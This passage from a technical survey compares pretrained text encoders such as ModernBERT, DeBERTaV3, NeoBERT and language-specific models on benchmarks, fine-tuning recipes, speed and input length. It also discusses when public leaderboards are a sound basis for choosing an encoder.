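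A single encoder can do well on both sides of the trade-off. Park and colleagues trained one on batches that mixed texts with 5% of tokens hidden and texts with 50% hidden, using a separate output layer for each ratio to predict the hidden tokens. It scored 89.4 on GLUE and 45.1 on BEIR, about the best score in each row of the table. With a shared output layer, the scores were 88.9 and 44.7. The half-point difference on GLUE is close to the noise, so the evidence for mixing the ratios is stronger than the evidence for separate layers.

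### One set of search datasets, three rankings

The order of the encoders also depends on how researchers fine-tune them for search. Le Breton and colleagues, who developed NeoBERT, gave every encoder the same 2,000 steps of training on a mixture of public datasets and then ran MTEB. Its retrieval category contains the same 15 datasets that Park and colleagues used for BEIR. These are the retrieval scores for base-size encoders in three papers:

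| Encoder | ModernBERT's developers | UltraBERT's developers | NeoBERT's developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38.9 | 36.7 | 28.3 |
| RoBERTa | 37.7 | 39.6 | 26.9 |
| NomicBERT | 41.0 | 42.0 | 30.5 |
| ModernBERT | 41.6 | 42.6 | 21.0 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 20.2 | – | 3.5 |

ModernBERT leads this group in two papers and trails BERT by 7 points in the third. The order of RoBERTa and BERT also varies between papers. Two results hold across recipes. NomicBERT beats both BERT and RoBERTa in all three papers, and DeBERTaV3 comes last in the two that list it. Park and colleagues left DeBERTaV3 out of their main tables, but they report that it averages 20.7 over several search benchmarks, against 45.3 for UltraBERT.

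The ranking also reverses among the larger models. NeoBERT beats ModernBERT-large by 8.5 points in its developers' retrieval test but trails it by 2.3 points in Park and colleagues' test. Across all seven MTEB categories, Le Breton and colleagues rank NeoBERT first with 51.3, ahead of BERT-large with 49.1 and ModernBERT-large with 46.9.

In the NeoBERT comparison, Le Breton and colleagues fine-tuned all the models identically to isolate the effect of pretraining, but they do not describe a search for each model's best learning rate. Park and colleagues did search, and found best rates of 0.0005 for ModernBERT-base, 0.0003 for BERT-base and 0.00005 for their own base encoder. The NeoBERT comparison is therefore more relevant to a team that can do only one short run than to one that tunes each model.

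### Monolingual and multilingual encoders

A developer working in Spanish can choose between a Spanish encoder and a multilingual one. Agerri and Agirre (2022), in *Lessons Learned from the Evaluation of Spanish Language Models*, compared the available Spanish encoders with each other and with multilingual models such as XLM-RoBERTa. The multilingual models did better. Earlier comparisons had left these models out, which is partly why Spanish encoders had looked like the best choice. Among the Spanish encoders there was no clear winner, and smaller models with a weaker reputation were competitive.

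In *How Good Is Your Tokenizer?*, Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2021) examined why monolingual and multilingual encoders differ, using nine languages and five tasks. A multilingual tokenizer has to divide its vocabulary among many languages, so it cuts words of poorly covered languages into more pieces. To separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the training text, they trained new monolingual models on the same data, some with a monolingual tokenizer and some with a multilingual one. They found that a tokenizer made for the language mattered about as much as the amount of training text. The multilingual model scored only slightly below the monolingual ones in languages that its vocabulary covers well. Giving it a tokenizer specialised for the language improved its scores in almost every language and task.

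This may explain why the results for Latvian differ from those for Spanish. Znotins estimates that XLM-RoBERTa saw about 1.2 billion tokens of Latvian, and trained new encoders on a Latvian corpus of 6.4 billion words. The Latvian RoBERTa beats XLM-RoBERTa-base by 14.6 points on judging whether sentences are acceptable, 5.1 on recognizing names and 6.5 on question answering. A larger model can partly make up for seeing less Latvian. XLM-RoBERTa-large, with 560 million parameters, gets a question-answering F1 of 71.6, which is higher than the score of any base-size Latvian encoder.

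The newer multilingual encoder mmBERT usually outperforms XLM-RoBERTa. In Latvian, at base size, it leads by 12.7 points on question answering but trails by 3.2 points on recognizing names, and both differences are much larger than the variation between seeds. An average over many languages would not show this difference between tasks in Latvian.

### Three designs in Latvian

Znotins provides a second controlled comparison of the RoBERTa, DeBERTaV3 and ModernBERT designs, after the French one. All the encoders were trained on 100 billion tokens from the same corpus, with the same tokenizer. The table gives averages over five fine-tuning seeds, with standard deviations for the base-size models.

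| Task | RoBERTa type | DeBERTaV3 type | ModernBERT, base | ModernBERT, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (Matthews correlation) | 50.7 ± 1.8 | 54.2 ± 1.3 | 48.0 ± 2.9 | 49.2 |
| Acceptability (Matthews correlation) | 59.0 ± 2.3 | 64.2 ± 1.5 | 57.1 ± 2.7 | 59.8 |
| Names, three main types (F1) | 88.7 ± 0.6 | 89.0 ± 1.0 | 85.1 ± 1.1 | 85.9 |
| Question answering (F1) | 58.1 ± 3.4 | 69.2 ± 1.5 | 69.0 ± 0.6 | 73.6 |
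| Likelier cause or effect (Matthews correlation) | 23.6 ± 8.8 | 52.5 ± 3.5 | 27.4 ± 3.4 | 42.0 |
| Word senses (accuracy) | 71.4 ± 0.6 | 78.9 ± 0.3 | 73.8 ± 0.5 | 77.6 |

The DeBERTaV3 type has the highest base-size score in every row, as it did in French, and it beats the much larger ModernBERT on everything except question answering. Its leads on names and question answering could easily be chance. The acceptability result needs some caution because the task, like CoLA, resembles RTD in that its bad sentences have deleted or swapped words. This resemblance can't explain the 5-point lead on word senses, where the encoder must match a word in context to its dictionary definition.

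ModernBERT's second place in French doesn't carry over to Latvian. In French it scored at least as high as the RoBERTa type on every task, but in Latvian it was clearly better on question answering and word senses and clearly worse on names. Its longer inputs may have helped with question answering, since Znotins notes that the long-context versions gained most on that task.

Both studies have only one pretraining run per model. But DeBERTaV3's design ranked first in two languages, with different corpora and teams, which is much stronger evidence than another set of English scores would be. This evidence covers only classification, tagging and question answering, because the Latvian study did not test search.

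The Latvian ranking also depended on tuning. Znotins first used the default settings of EuroEval, the benchmark that supplies most of the small tasks, and got unstable rankings. Trying five learning rates for each model and allowing more time before stopping a run stabilized them.

### ModernBERT wins in Polish

In *Polish ModernBERT*, Perełkiewicz, Dadas and colleagues (2026) trained base and large versions of ModernBERT for Polish and tested them on 30 tasks. The base version that accepts 8,192 tokens averaged 83.99 and the large one 85.11, the best results among the Polish encoders they tested.

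The Polish result doesn't contradict the French and Latvian ones, because the earlier Polish encoders are mostly of the BERT and RoBERTa types, and the comparison included no Polish DeBERTaV3 trained on the same text as ModernBERT. The Polish models also differ in training text and recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

Much of the improvement comes from long documents. On five tasks made for long inputs, the base model scores 77.15, compared with 67.47 for a Polish RoBERTa that accepts inputs of the same length. If all 30 tasks count equally, these five add 1.6 points to the overall lead. For the large models, the gap on long documents is only 2.6 points, which adds 0.4 points to the overall lead.

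Perełkiewicz and colleagues created the long-document benchmark themselves, using a language model to translate English court cases and plot summaries. One person checked 50 examples from each task. The translations could favour some encoders over others, but it would take a strong bias to produce a gap of almost 10 points.

The team also chose its training recipe by validation scores on KLEJ, a Polish counterpart of GLUE that supplies nine of the 30 tasks. Copying the original English recipe had given lower scores. This is a sensible way to build an encoder, but the older models could not be adapted to the benchmark like this.

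These studies suggest that DeBERTaV3's design does best on short texts when the training data is the same, and that ModernBERT's gains are largest on long ones. TabiBERT fits this rough pattern, since it was strongest on long Turkish passages. Similar modern encoders now exist for Ukrainian, Hebrew, Finnish and Brazilian Portuguese, so other teams can check whether the pattern holds in those languages.

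### One hundred copies of BERT

Even within one language and task, a model with a high score may still do poorly on unusual inputs. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the same BERT checkpoint on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the head and the order of the examples. Accuracy on MNLI's development set ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

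They then tested all 100 networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs for which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a text entails any sentence made of the same words. This usually works on MNLI, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". The networks' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs with subject and object swapped like this.

MNLI contains few examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so networks can reach the same score whether or not they follow it. A developer could not have used the MNLI scores to pick the better networks. All 100 networks started from the same encoder, so the encoder can't have caused the differences between them.

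Comparing two encoders on this kind of test therefore takes many runs. If accuracy on swapped pairs varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the averages of five runs per encoder has a standard error of 9.5 points, so even a 15-point lead could be chance. If word order matters in an application, it makes more sense to fine-tune several networks, test each on such cases and keep the best one.

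HANS is an extreme case, because it was built to expose specific shortcuts. Rankings tend to change less on ordinary new data. In the SQuAD experiments with new questions, for example, the order of more than 100 models stayed largely the same, even on product reviews.

### How often the order carries over

The table uses Park and colleagues' published scores to show how closely the encoders' ranking on GLUE matches their ranking on six other benchmarks, measured by Spearman correlation.

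| Benchmark | Eight base-size encoders | Nine larger encoders |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (question answering) | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| RewardBench (choosing the better answer) | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| BEIR (search) | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LongEmbed (search in long documents) | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Few-NERD (names) | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| MultiCoNER v2 (names in lowercase text) | −0.13 | 0.40 |

With eight encoders, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, so most of these values are imprecise. They still show that GLUE scores predict performance fairly well on question answering and search, but poorly on finding names. Part of the agreement arises because newer encoders have trained on far more text and tend to score higher on most benchmarks.

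A GLUE lead of at least two points is a useful hint about which encoder will do better at search, but a smaller lead is only a weak one. Of the 32 pairs of encoders at least two points apart on GLUE, 28 have the same order on BEIR, compared with 23 of the 32 closer pairs.

None of these encoders was pretrained with replaced token detection (RTD), as DeBERTaV3 was. If DeBERTaV3 is added to the base-size group and placed last on BEIR, the correlation between GLUE and BEIR falls from 0.71 to 0.54. It would score below all five encoders on BEIR that it beats on GLUE. A correlation calculated from past models therefore predicts little about an encoder with a different kind of pretraining.

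### Speed and input length

Accuracy tables leave out differences that can matter more to a user than a point on GLUE. Warner and colleagues measured how many thousand tokens per second the base-size encoders process on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card:

| Encoder | All inputs 512 tokens | Varied lengths, 256 tokens on average | All inputs 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 180 | 90 | Not supported |
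| DeBERTaV3 | 70 | 35 | Not supported |
| GTE-en-MLM | 124 | 62 | 47 |
| ModernBERT | 148 | 147 | 124 |

BERT is the fastest when every input fills its 512-token limit. Real texts vary in length, and most encoders pad the shorter ones with empty tokens, which wastes computation. ModernBERT removes the empty tokens. Processing a billion documents that average 256 tokens would take about 20 days on this card with ModernBERT, 33 with BERT and 84 with DeBERTaV3.

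These speeds depend on software as well as model design. An optional library that removes empty tokens doubles GTE-en-MLM's speed on short inputs of varying length. Shtopko and colleagues rewrote DeBERTa's attention code, and their version runs DeBERTaV3-base 2.3 times as fast at 512 tokens and 10 times as fast at 4,096 on a different graphics card. Existing DeBERTaV3 checkpoints work with the new code unchanged. If the speed-up at 512 tokens were the same on the RTX 4090, DeBERTaV3 would be about as fast as ModernBERT on inputs that are all 512 tokens long.

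Speed rankings can be as unstable as accuracy rankings. In the table above, ModernBERT slows by 16% when inputs grow from 512 to 8,192 tokens. Le Breton and colleagues measured a 73% drop on an A100 data-centre chip, and found NeoBERT almost twice as fast as ModernBERT at the longer length. Differences in hardware, software and batch size probably all contribute, so it is best to measure speed on the machine that will run the encoder.

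An encoder's input limit can rule it out for tasks with long documents. In one LongEmbed task, a passkey is hidden in a document and the encoder has to find the right document. Park and colleagues found that encoders limited to 512 tokens fail on documents longer than about 1,000 tokens, while UltraBERT, which accepts 32,768, is right 99% of the time at every length tested. Their GLUE results can't show this difference because inputs were cut off at 128 tokens.

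But a high token limit doesn't guarantee good results on long texts. GTE-en-MLM and ModernBERT both accept 8,192 tokens. In single-vector search over long documents, GTE-en-MLM scores 34.3 and ModernBERT scores 27.4 when both are trained only on short passages. Further training on long documents brings them to 44.4 and 44.0. In multi-vector search, ModernBERT scores 80.2 and GTE-en-MLM scores 69.3.

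### When to rely on a public table

A public table is a good basis for choosing an encoder if the job, language and text length are similar to those in the benchmark and the margin is large. Someone who needs single-vector search in English can reject DeBERTaV3 without testing it, because three teams with different recipes all found it far behind. For classifying short French texts, a DeBERTaV3 design is a good one to try first.

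Testing encoders on one's own data is worthwhile when published rankings disagree, as they do for BERT and ModernBERT in search, or when the texts are unusual. For example, the best encoder for customer messages without capital letters could differ from the best one for edited news. If the language isn't English, the test should include at least one multilingual encoder. Each candidate needs its own search over learning rates, and the examples used to choose the rate should be separate from those used for the final score.

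The smallest difference such a test can detect depends on the number of labelled examples. If two encoders disagree on 10% of a company's messages, a test on 1,000 labelled messages can detect a difference of about 2.8 points, while a test on 200 can detect only differences of about 6 points or more. A company with only 200 labelled messages could label more, or choose the encoder that is cheaper to run.
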